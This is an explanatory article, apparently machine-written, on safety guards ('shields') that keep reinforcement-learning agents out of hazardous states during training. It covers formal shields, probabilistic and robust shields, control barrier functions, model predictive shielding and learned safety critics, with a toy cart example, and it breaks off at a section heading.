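# Safety guards that keep reinforcement-learning agents out of hazardous states during training

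## What is a safety guard, and why does training need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and earns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent did. Over many repetitions, the agent comes to favour the actions that earned the most reward. Engineers have used the method to train Go programs, robot controllers and driving systems. However, the agent mostly learns that an action is bad by taking it. This is harmless in a video game, but a factory robot arm learning to assemble parts, an example in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), might begin by flailing at random near people. Researchers call this the problem of safe exploration.

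A safety guard is a mechanism outside the reward-seeking part of the agent. It checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces dangerous ones before they take effect. It works during training, when the agent still knows little, and it can stay in place afterwards.

One way to avoid the problem is to train in simulation, where most of reinforcement learning's successes have come from. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect simulation to stop being enough, because a good enough simulator may be too hard to build for very complex systems or ones that deal with people. Training would then move into the real world.

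### A cart and a wall

A toy example can introduce most of the vocabulary. A cart rolls along a track that ends in a wall. Its *state* consists of its distance d to the wall, in cells, and its speed v, from 0 to 3. At each step it takes one of three *actions*, braking, coasting or accelerating, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 (never below 0 or above 3). It then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. If it reaches the wall, it crashes. Suppose it earns one point of reward for each cell it covers, so moving faster earns more reward per step.

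A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the *task policy* is the part of the agent that picks actions to earn reward. The agent is trained to raise the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away adds 0.729 to the return. *Exploration* means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best, to learn what they do. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

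When the cart is three cells from the wall at speed 3, it has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Braking moves it two cells, leaving it one cell from the wall at speed 2. Braking again moves it one more cell, into the wall. Coasting or accelerating makes it crash sooner. From four cells away at the same speed, the cart can stop in time by braking three times, which takes it to d = 2, then to d = 1, and then to a standstill.

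A *hazardous state* is one that counts as a failure, here d = 0, and each entry into one is a *violation*. An *irrecoverable state*, such as d = 3, v = 3, is not yet a failure, but every choice of actions from it leads to one. The *safe set* contains the remaining states, from which the cart can avoid the wall forever with the right actions. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, draw the same distinction with a car and a pedestrian. Braking from speed v takes the cart v(v − 1)/2 cells, so a state is safe when d is larger than that.

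| Speed | Cells covered while braking to a stop | Irrecoverable distances | Safe distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1 or more |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 or more |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 or more |

For realistic systems, computing the safe set is a substantial task. Even the small table, though, shows that a guard must look more than one step ahead. At d = 6 and v = 2, accelerating takes the cart to d = 3 and v = 3. A guard that checked only for a collision in the next step would find none and allow the action, after which the cart could no longer avoid a collision. The guard must therefore block the acceleration when the cart is still six cells away, before there is any visible sign of danger. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long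 before anything abnormal shows up.

### Why a penalty comes too late

Why not just take away points for crashing? In one sense that works. Suppose a crash traps the cart in a state that costs C points at every later step. Thomas and colleagues prove, for worlds without chance, that the best possible policy then never takes a dangerous action, provided that

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards in a single step, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between a dangerous action and the failure it makes inevitable. The cart's rewards range from 0 to 3, and H is 3 (accelerating at six cells, then braking twice without preventing the failure). With γ = 0.9, a penalty above about 1.1 points a step is enough.

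In practice, the right penalty weight is harder to find. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but had a very high level of safety violations. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

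More seriously, the theorem applies to the best possible policy, which the agent has only at the end of learning, if all goes well. It does not limit the number of crashes along the way. For example, Q-learning, a textbook method, keeps a table with an estimate of the return that follows each pair of state and action. Suppose all the entries start at zero. After each step, the method updates only the entry for the action just taken, using the reward received and the best entry for the next state. How many times must the agent crash before the table shows that accelerating at six cells is a mistake?

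The state d = 1, v = 2 looks harmless until the cart has tried all three actions there and crashed each time. The fourth run also ends in a crash, and it carries the bad value back to the entry for braking at d = 3, v = 3. Coasting and accelerating from that state each lead to one more crash. The bad value reaches the entry for accelerating at six cells only on the seventh run, when the cart is already on its way to its seventh crash. Even a penalty of a million points would not prevent any of these crashes. Methods that replay stored experience need fewer crashes, as do neural networks that generalise from one state to similar ones, but an agent with no prior knowledge cannot be sure of avoiding them all, because it has to try the dangerous action or something like it.

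The crashes don't stop once the table is right, because many learners explore by picking a random action some fraction of the time. If that fraction is 10 per cent, the cart will still accelerate on about one in thirty visits to d = 6, v = 2. *Assured RL* (2020) compared such a learner with one that permanently discards any action it has found to be unsafe, in a navigation task where hitting a wall was the violation. The two learned the task at a similar pace. The ordinary learner kept hitting walls, since random exploration can pick even an action whose value is minus infinity, while the other learner's count of collisions levelled off. Neural networks can also forget a danger they had learned to avoid, as one experiment with human overseers found.

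*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) shows formally that a learner that must be safe in every round has to start inside a set of actions already known to be safe and stay there until it can verify that another action is safe. If nothing it observes inside the set can verify that any action outside is safe, it never leaves the set, and its shortfall against the best safe choice grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is why Alshiekh and colleagues hold that exploration without any violations requires external knowledge.

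A simulation by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shows the difference such knowledge makes. A delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, which the researchers modelled as trying to hit it. They trained the delivery drone with and without a *shield*, a guard computed from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. In both cases, a collision reduced its reward. Without the shield, the drone learned to avoid collisions, but only after many safety violations. With the shield, it had none. The model was exactly right in this simulation, which is the most favourable case for a shield.

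### Where the guard sits

In the ordinary training loop, the task policy receives the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. A guard can act before the policy picks by removing the dangerous actions. At d = 6, v = 2, for example, it leaves only "brake" and "coast". It can also act after the policy picks by replacing a dangerous action with the nearest safe one, such as "coast" when the policy picks "accelerate".

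Könighofer and colleagues describe the practical trade-off between the two kinds of guard. A guard that removes actions beforehand leaves the final decision to the agent, and it is simple to use when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. A guard that overrules the agent afterwards works with almost any algorithm but can teach the agent the wrong lesson. Suppose the cart picks "accelerate" and the guard makes it coast instead. If the training code records the good result under "accelerate", the agent learns that accelerating at six cells is fine. The code should credit the reward to the action that the guard substituted.

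A guard that always braked would be perfectly safe, but the cart would never move. So designers also want a guard to be *permissive*, meaning that it blocks few safe actions. If a gust or an error in the model has already pushed the system out of the safe set, no safe action is left, and a *fallback policy* has to take over, for instance by braking as hard as it can.

### Three different goals

The strictest goal is zero violations at every step, both during and after training. This requires a model that covers everything the environment might do, and it can be too restrictive. Suppose the cart's brakes sometimes fail, so that it coasts when it should slow down. A guard that must allow for brake failure at every step has to treat any movement as unsafe, so it never lets the cart move.

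When a system has unreliable parts, limiting the probability of a violation is more realistic. The guard allows an action if, with the safest behaviour afterwards, the chance of failure within the next h steps is at most some small number ε. The horizon h has to be finite in most such systems, because even a tiny risk becomes a certainty if it is repeated forever. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the agent may not choose the safest behaviour afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues describe a run of four steps, each offering a risky action with a 10 per cent chance of failure and a harmless alternative, where the limit for the whole run is also 10 per cent. The guard permits the risky action at every step, since the agent could still choose the harmless alternative from then on. An agent that takes the risky action every time fails in about 34 per cent of runs.

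The loosest goal is to limit average cost, such as the average number of violations per run. *Constrained reinforcement learning* pursues this goal without blocking any single action, and papers on guards usually compare their methods with it. The designer assigns a cost to each violation and sets a budget b, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost J_C stays within b. Lagrangian methods subtract λ times the cost from the reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the price of a violation. After each round, λ changes by α(J_C − b), where α is a step size, so it rises when costs exceed the budget and falls when they are below it. OpenAI compares this to raising a self-driving car's collision fine until the car meets a chosen collision rate.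 Because λ rises only after costs exceed the budget, policies can break the budget during training. Constrained Policy Optimization, by Achiam and colleagues, instead picks each new policy from those close to the current one whose predicted cost fits the budget. It guarantees that the true cost exceeds b by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)², where δ limits the size of the update and ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that margin is 1,400 times ε_C, which is very loose, although in their simpler simulations the cost tracked the limit almost exactly. Ray and colleagues later found that Lagrangian methods did better on a broader set of tasks, but other methods still build on the algorithm, for example *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

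It also matters whether a study counts violations from the start of training. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies score the return and cost of the finished policy, which leaves out every violation during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) notes that the usual constrained methods guarantee compliance only in the limit, after a possibly unbounded number of *training violations* (those that occur before learning ends). Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the average cost over the whole of training, which is the relevant measure for a guard meant to prevent violations during learning.

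### Where a guard gets its knowledge

A guard can only block what it can recognise as dangerous. An engineer can often list the hazardous states, such as a cart at the wall or a robot on the floor. Irrecoverable states are harder to identify, as Thomas and colleagues note, because that takes knowledge of how the system moves.

That knowledge can come from a model supplied in advance, such as the cart's rules of motion. The guard can then work out which states are dangerous before the agent takes a step, but its guarantee is only as good as the model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the guard will let the agent enter it.

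The other source is records of accidents and near-accidents, from which a guard learns to recognise danger. This works where nobody can write the rules down, but the accidents have to happen first. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, an algorithm can identify all the unsafe actions in an unknown environment within a finite expected number of trials, though the designer has to trade the speed of detection against exposure to unsafe events. The cart's seven crashes might happen in a simulator, to an earlier cart whose logs survive, or to the cart itself in its first hour of training, unless a person is there to brake before it hits a wall.

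## How is a shield built when the rules of the environment are known?

If engineers know the cart's rules of motion, they can compute which actions to forbid in each state before training begins, so no cart has to crash. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a way to do this that comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. It takes a safety rule and a rough description of how the environment behaves, and produces a list of allowed actions for every state.

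### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

The rule has to be precise enough for a computer to check. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in *linear temporal logic*, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The operator X means "at the next step", and G means "at every step from now on", so the cart's rule is G(d > 0).

Their own running example, a hot-water tank, needs more. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Whenever the controller opens or closes the inflow valve, it must keep the new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears the valve out. With one step per second, the rule reads:

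G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

The third line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The fourth line is the same with "open" and "closed" swapped. All of these are *safety* rules in the technical sense, meaning that any violation occurs at a definite moment. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the tank eventually fills up" is not, because no finite wait can prove that it never will.

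Software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events step by step and switches to an error state at the first breach. The cart's automaton only has to check the distance, while the tank's also has to track the time since the valve last changed.

The second input is an *abstraction*, a simplified model with finitely many states that keeps only what matters for the rule. For the tank, it records that up to 1 litre flows out each second, and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. It omits the heater's energy use, which depends on the water level in a way nobody has written down. The agent can learn that part by trial and error, since mistakes only waste energy. An abstraction can be crude, but it must include everything the real environment might do. If it also includes things that never happen, the shield is just as safe but allows fewer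 actions.

The computer then treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment responds with anything the abstraction permits. The agent loses if the play ever breaks the rule. Treating the environment as an opponent is a convenient way to cover every case, even though it isn't really trying to cause harm. The states from which the agent can avoid losing, however long the game lasts, make up the *winning region*, which is the safe set under the model.

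The computer finds the winning region by working backwards from failure. The cart's movement involves no chance, so each action has only one possible result from a given state. In round one, the computer marks every state (d, v) from which all three actions hit the wall immediately. These are (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). In round two, it marks every state from which all three actions lead to the wall or to a marked state. This adds (3, 3), where braking leads to (1, 2) and the other two actions lead to the wall. Round three adds nothing, so the process stops. From (4, 3), for example, the cart can brake to (2, 2), which is unmarked. The four marked states are the irrecoverable ones in the earlier table.

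The shield allows an action if it leads to a state in the winning region. Take d = 4 and v = 2. Accelerating leads to (1, 3), which round one marked, so the shield forbids it. Coasting leads to (2, 2), from which the cart can brake twice and stop one cell short of the wall, so the shield allows it. Braking is also fine. The same check for every state gives the complete shield, with distances to the wall in the cells:

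| Speed | No safe action | Brake only | Brake or coast | All three actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 | 2 or more |
| 1 | none | 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 or more |
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 | none | 7 or more |

In the tank example, the environment can respond in more than one way, so an action is safe only if every possible response leaves the agent in the winning region. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the valve must stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres might flow in and none flow out. The level would then reach 100, which the rule forbids. At 93 litres the worst case is 99, so the shield allows the valve to open at 93 and blocks it above that. At the lower end, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The full game has 602 states,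 and the computer built the shield in less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never lets the agent break the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction describes. If a burst pipe drained 5 litres a second, the guarantee would no longer hold. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. A more permissive shield would therefore need better knowledge of the environment.

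### Training with a shield attached

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield *preemptive* if it acts before the agent chooses and *post-posed* if it acts afterwards. With a preemptive shield, the agent in effect faces a different Markov decision process, one without the unsafe actions, so any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one. If the rule depends on the past, this holds only when the agent can see the shield's memory, such as the number of seconds since the valve last moved. Otherwise the list of allowed actions would appear to change for no reason.

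For a post-posed shield, the same argument works if the shield chooses replacements consistently (always the same one, or at random with fixed probabilities). Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the training code to treat a rejected action. The code can penalize the action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out, or credit it with the replacement's reward, in which case the agent learns the wrong lesson described earlier. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

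They also suggest letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions and having the shield carry out the first safe one. This follows the agent's preferences more closely than a fixed replacement does, and the agent can learn about several actions from a single step.

In one of their experiments, a simulated car was trained to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. At each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees. The learner was a neural network that received the car's position and heading. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The car could make a right-angle turn in twelve steps, or 36 pixels of travel, which helps to explain why such a coarse description was enough. The computer built each version of the shield in 2 seconds. The unshielded car improved over time but was still crashing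 when the experiment ended. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster.

In a second experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Building the shield took 0.6 seconds. The robot found the best route only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for refused ones; otherwise, it settled on a worse route. Both environments were small, and the abstract model of the grid was exact.

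### Allowing a little risk

A shield that ruled out every risk would never let the cart with unreliable brakes move. A *probabilistic shield* instead allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching each one. The last factor is the probability of a violation within the remaining h − 1 steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible from s′ on. The horizon h can be infinite.

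Suppose the cart's brakes fail 1 per cent of the time and the cart coasts when they do. At d = 4 and v = 2, accelerating makes a crash certain, so its risk is 100 per cent. Coasting leads to (2, 2), from which the brakes must work twice in a row, so its risk is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. Braking has a risk of about 0.02 per cent, because the cart crashes only if the brakes fail more than once. A shield with a threshold of 5 per cent allows both coasting and braking, while a threshold of 1 per cent allows only braking. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

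Programs called probabilistic model checkers can compute these risks for every state and action before training starts. Pranger and Könighofer built a Python library, TempestPy, that connects one of these checkers to standard reinforcement-learning software. They also released MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile characters. The software writes the formal model of each grid world automatically, so the shield's model matches the environment exactly. This spares users the hardest step, writing the model themselves, but only for these environments. The current version lists every state one by one, which limits it to small worlds.

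Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with and without shields in two of the grid worlds and averaged the results over five runs. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping. The shielded agents, with thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second world, a character tried to catch the agent. The shield was built on the assumption that this character would always make the worst possible move, and its threshold was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the character effectively, and its reward stayed low.

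### How small risks add up

The shielded agents still fell into the lava because the threshold applies to each action separately, and an agent takes many actions. If it takes a 1 per cent risk at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The failures in the earlier example of four risky steps have the same cause. A threshold of zero avoids the problem because the total risk of any number of zero-risk steps is still zero.

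A short horizon causes a related problem. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied how many steps ahead the shield looked while keeping the threshold at 5 per cent. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses at the start between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, while the other offers a higher reward but the agent may slip into an unsafe state. In the "gravity" environment, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and the share of runs in which it failed.

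| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: failures | Gravity: reward | Gravity: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no safer than one that looked 6 steps ahead, because the agent still took the riskier road in both cases. A horizon of 100 steps eliminated the failures all at once. In the gravity environment, longer horizons reduced failures gradually, but the agent gave up most of its reward. Readers can therefore tell little about safety from a threshold of "5 per cent" unless the designer also states the horizon and the number of decisions in a run.

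One remedy is to give the agent a *risk budget* for the whole run. The shield tracks the remaining budget and allows only choices whose expected risk fits within it. Suppose the budget is 10 per cent in the four-step example. If the agent takes the risky action at the first step, that action's 10 per cent chance of failure uses up the budget. If it survives, it must choose the harmless action at the remaining three steps, so the overall chance of failure is 10 per cent. The agent could also spread its budget over several steps by taking the risky action only some of the time.

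### When the probabilities are only estimates

Computing risks requires the probability of every outcome, which engineers rarely know exactly. They can estimate these probabilities from data, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact can be dangerously wrong. If an action caused no failures in 100 trials, its estimated risk is zero, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson) extends up to 3.6 per cent. With 10,000 trials and no failures, it extends up to only 0.04 per cent.

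In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build the shield from such intervals. They assume that each probability takes the worst value in its interval, and they combine this with a risk budget for the whole run. They prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield permits keeps the chance of breaking the rule below the chosen limit, both during and after training. In their experiments, they set the confidence that all the intervals were correct to 95 per cent.

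The guarantee requires a model with finitely many safety-relevant states, and data. The researchers used a simulator to sample every action in every state, taking 10 to 20,000 samples of each pair. At 10,000 samples per pair, an environment with 1,000 states and four actions would need 40 million samples. The simulator only has to reproduce the safety-relevant part of the environment. The designer must also know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability of any possible transition. Without that knowledge, no amount of data could rule out a rare transition that had never been sampled.

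They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the safety target when the number of samples was small or moderate, though their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the target but were very restrictive with few samples, and in one Pac-Man version the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the target. As the number of samples grew, rewards approached those achieved with a shield built from the true probabilities. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes per run and three runs per setting, too few to detect a small excess over the limit, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the experiments.

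Brorholt and colleagues address a harder case, where no simulator exists and the agent has to collect the data itself. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent starts with a cautious shield. Every 1,000 episodes, the software re-estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and computes a new shield. The researchers hope the shield becomes more permissive as the estimates improve.

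However, a cautious shield can prevent its own improvement. If it blocks an action because too little is known about it, the agent never tries the action and never gathers the missing data. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* describes the same deadlock for learners that must be safe at every step. Brorholt and colleagues avoid it by letting the agent bypass the shield at 5 per cent of steps and pick any action at random, including forbidden ones. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

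Because of these unguarded steps, the method cannot guarantee safety during training. Even for the model itself, only one of the estimation methods tested gives a statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data, and it is not the default. Over 100 repetitions, however, the adaptive shield allowed about as many training violations in most environments as a shield that knew the true probabilities. In the gravity environment, the final policy trained with the adaptive shield failed in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 99.2 per cent for an agent trained without a shield, but it earned less than half the reward of the agent whose shield knew the true probabilities.

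In another environment, the agent had to steer an aircraft away from a second plane that changed altitude at random. The final policy failed in about 8 per cent of runs, although the shield's threshold was 5 per cent. The second plane's movements took a lot of data to learn. For much of the training, the shield found no action below the threshold and had to allow the least risky ones.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that needs no model of the environment. It trains a neural network to estimate the lowest expected future cost still achievable after each action. The agent starts with a budget for its expected total cost and proposes a probability for each action. If the proposal would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget.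 Suppose the budget is 0.5, the agent proposes an action with a cost of 1, and another action has a cost of 0. The shield then makes the agent choose between them with equal probability, whereas a classic shield would forbid the costly action.

The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, because ProSh limits the average cost and does not rule out any particular violation. If the network's largest error in any state is Δ, the expected cost can also exceed the initial budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which is as large as the cost limit in four of the six test tasks. The proof that the shield still permits the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

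In practice, ProSh did better than this bound suggests. The researchers ran it three times on each of six simulated robot tasks. In two tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within its cost limit throughout training. In two tasks that involved driving in circles, it stayed within the limit after a few early steps. In the two hardest tasks, where robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. One competing method was always safe on those two tasks but earned almost no reward. All of this depends on how well a neural network can predict danger, which the next section covers.

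### Continuous systems

A real cart's distance and speed can take any value, so a table of states can't cover them all. Control engineers have developed several kinds of *safety filter* for such systems. They differ mainly in how much computation happens in advance and how much happens at each step.

The closest relative of the cart's table is a *reachability value function*. For each state x, the value V(x) is the smallest margin to failure that the system will ever have if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances, such as wind, are as bad as possible. The computer starts with the present margin ℓ(x) and repeatedly applies

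V(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

until the values stop changing. This is the same backward calculation as before, except that it records how close the system comes to failure instead of only whether it fails. For the toy cart, the answer is V = d − v(v − 1)/2, the distance left after braking to a stop. At d = 4 and v = 3, that is one cell. At d = 3 and v = 3, it is zero, which means a crash. The filter leaves the task policy alone as long as its action leads to a state with a positive value. Otherwise, it takes the action that leads to the highest value.

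The designer must know the equations of motion and a bound on the disturbances. The filter is then as permissive as that knowledge allows, apart from small errors due to the grid on which the computer stores the values. This grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, a cart with two variables needs 10,000 grid points, while a drone with twelve, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, would need 10^24. Neural networks can approximate the value function for larger systems, but the approximation lacks the same guarantee.

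A *control barrier function* avoids the grid because the designer supplies a formula for the safe set. The formula gives a number B(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then limits how fast B may fall:

dB/dt ≥ −α · B

The filter allows B to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where B is large, but doesn't allow it to fall at all at the edge, so the system cannot cross. The constant α sets how late the filter intervenes.

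A full-sized cart that can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, so a natural choice is B = d − v²/4. Suppose the cart is travelling at 4 metres per second and α is 1. At 12 metres from the wall, the filter lets it accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. At 8 metres, it may keep its speed but not increase it. At 6 metres, it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, and at 4 metres it must brake as hard as it can. The filter changes the task policy's action only as much as these limits require.

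At each step, the computer looks for the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. For many mechanical systems, this is a small optimisation problem that takes milliseconds to solve, even with many variables. Finding a suitable formula beforehand is harder. It must guarantee that the motors or brakes are strong enough to satisfy the limit everywhere in the safe set. For a cart, the stopping distance is enough, but there is no general way to find such a formula for a walking robot. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this approach also tends to need explicit, smooth equations of motion, which many reinforcement-learning problems do not provide.

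*Model predictive shielding* requires a simulator and a fallback policy, such as "brake until stationary", but no grid or formula for the safe set. When the agent proposes an action, the guard simulates that action followed by N steps of the fallback policy. If the simulated system comes safely to rest, the guard allows the action. If not, the fallback policy takes over in the real system.

The guard keeps the system safe by allowing an action only after checking that the fallback policy works from the state that follows. If it rejects the agent's next proposal, it can use the fallback policy, which it has already checked from the current state. The system therefore always has a working fallback, as long as it starts in a state from which the fallback policy works.

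At each step, the computer simulates only one short sequence, so the method can handle systems with many variables. However, the guard counts a state as safe only if its fallback policy works there. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop might still be able to steer around it, but a guard whose fallback policy only brakes will never let the car get that close. The guard can also respond more strongly than necessary. If the agent tries to accelerate the toy cart at d = 4 and v = 2, this guard makes it brake, although coasting would also have been safe.

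*Predictive safety filters*, which come from control engineering, reduce this problem by planning a new fallback at each step instead of fixing one in advance. An optimiser searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the agent's proposal and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. This makes the filter more permissive, but it must solve a potentially difficult optimisation problem before every action, and the designer needs a model that the optimiser can use.

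Banerjee and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that the fallback policy doesn't take the task into account. If an obstacle stands between an agent and its goal, model predictive shielding stops the agent in front of it every time, so the agent gets little chance to learn to go around. The researchers measure the loss as *recovery regret*, the expected difference between the best return available from a state and the return after the fallback policy's action there.

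In their *dynamic* version, a planner chooses the replacement action. It searches for the sequence of n steps that maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + γ · R(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(n−1) · R(s_(n−1), a_(n−1)) + γ^n · Q(s_n, a_n)

and considers only sequences along which the original fallback policy would still work at every state. R is the reward for each step. Q is the agent's own learned estimate of the return after the plan ends, which lets the planner take account of things beyond its horizon. In one of their illustrations, two routes around an obstacle look equally good over the planned steps, but one later runs through a puddle that lowers the reward. The planner chooses the other route because the learned estimate already reflects the puddle. If the planner finds no suitable sequence, the original fallback policy takes over, so the method is as safe as before.

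The training code also records a large penalty whenever the guard has to replace an action the agent proposes, and the agent learns from the planner's replacements. On 13 benchmark tasks, the dynamic version intervened 76 per cent less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and its final returns were 29 per cent higher. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that recovery regret shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, but the computation needed for planning grows exponentially too. With five possible actions per step, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps. The researchers found that a short horizon was enough in practice.

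The safety proof for model predictive shielding assumes that the simulator predicts the next state exactly and that the environment has no randomness. Both assumptions hold in a simulated benchmark. On a physical robot, a patch of ice missing from the simulator could make the fallback policy fail just when the guard relies on it. Other researchers have extended the method to systems with random disturbances, but the designer still has to describe those disturbances in advance.

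## How can a neural network learn to predict danger?

Most of the guards described so far need a model of the environment or a simulator. For a robot hand that turns a cube, or an arm that works from camera images, engineers may not have a good enough model. But they can usually recognise a failure, such as a dropped cube or a collision. A *safety critic* is a neural network that learns from these failures. Given a state and a proposed action, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a later failure. A guard can then block any action that scores too high. Several later methods build on the version that Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues described in *Learning to be Safe* (2020).

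### From one failure to a score for every action

The critic's score for taking action a in state s follows a recursive equation:

Q(s, a) = 1, if s is a failure

Q(s, a) = γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], if it is not

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent picks there, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ works as it does for rewards, though designers often choose a lower value for danger.

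The equation comes from scoring a failed run backwards from its end. The failure state scores 1, and an action taken k steps earlier scores γ^k. If an action can lead to several runs, its score is their average, weighted by how likely each one is, with runs without a failure counting as 0. The equation computes this average one step at a time, so the critic can learn from single steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a failure label. The steps don't have to come from the same run.

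If the cart accelerates when it is six cells from the wall and moving at a speed of 2, it crashes on the third step whatever it does next. With γ = 0.9, accelerating there scores 0.9³, or about 0.73.

An untrained network gives arbitrary scores. For each recorded step, the training software works out a target y from the equation and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

(Q(s, a) − y)²

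where y is 1 if s is a failure and γ · Q̄(s′, a′) if it is not. Suppose the network gives an action a score of 0.2, while the next step scores 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.45, so the software nudges the score upwards. Over many such adjustments, the danger spreads back from the failure states to the actions that led there.

Q̄ comes from the *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. Without the copy, every update to the critic would also shift the target it is trained to match, and errors could compound. In most of the experiments in *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) moved the copy only 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic at each update.

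### Why the score is not a probability

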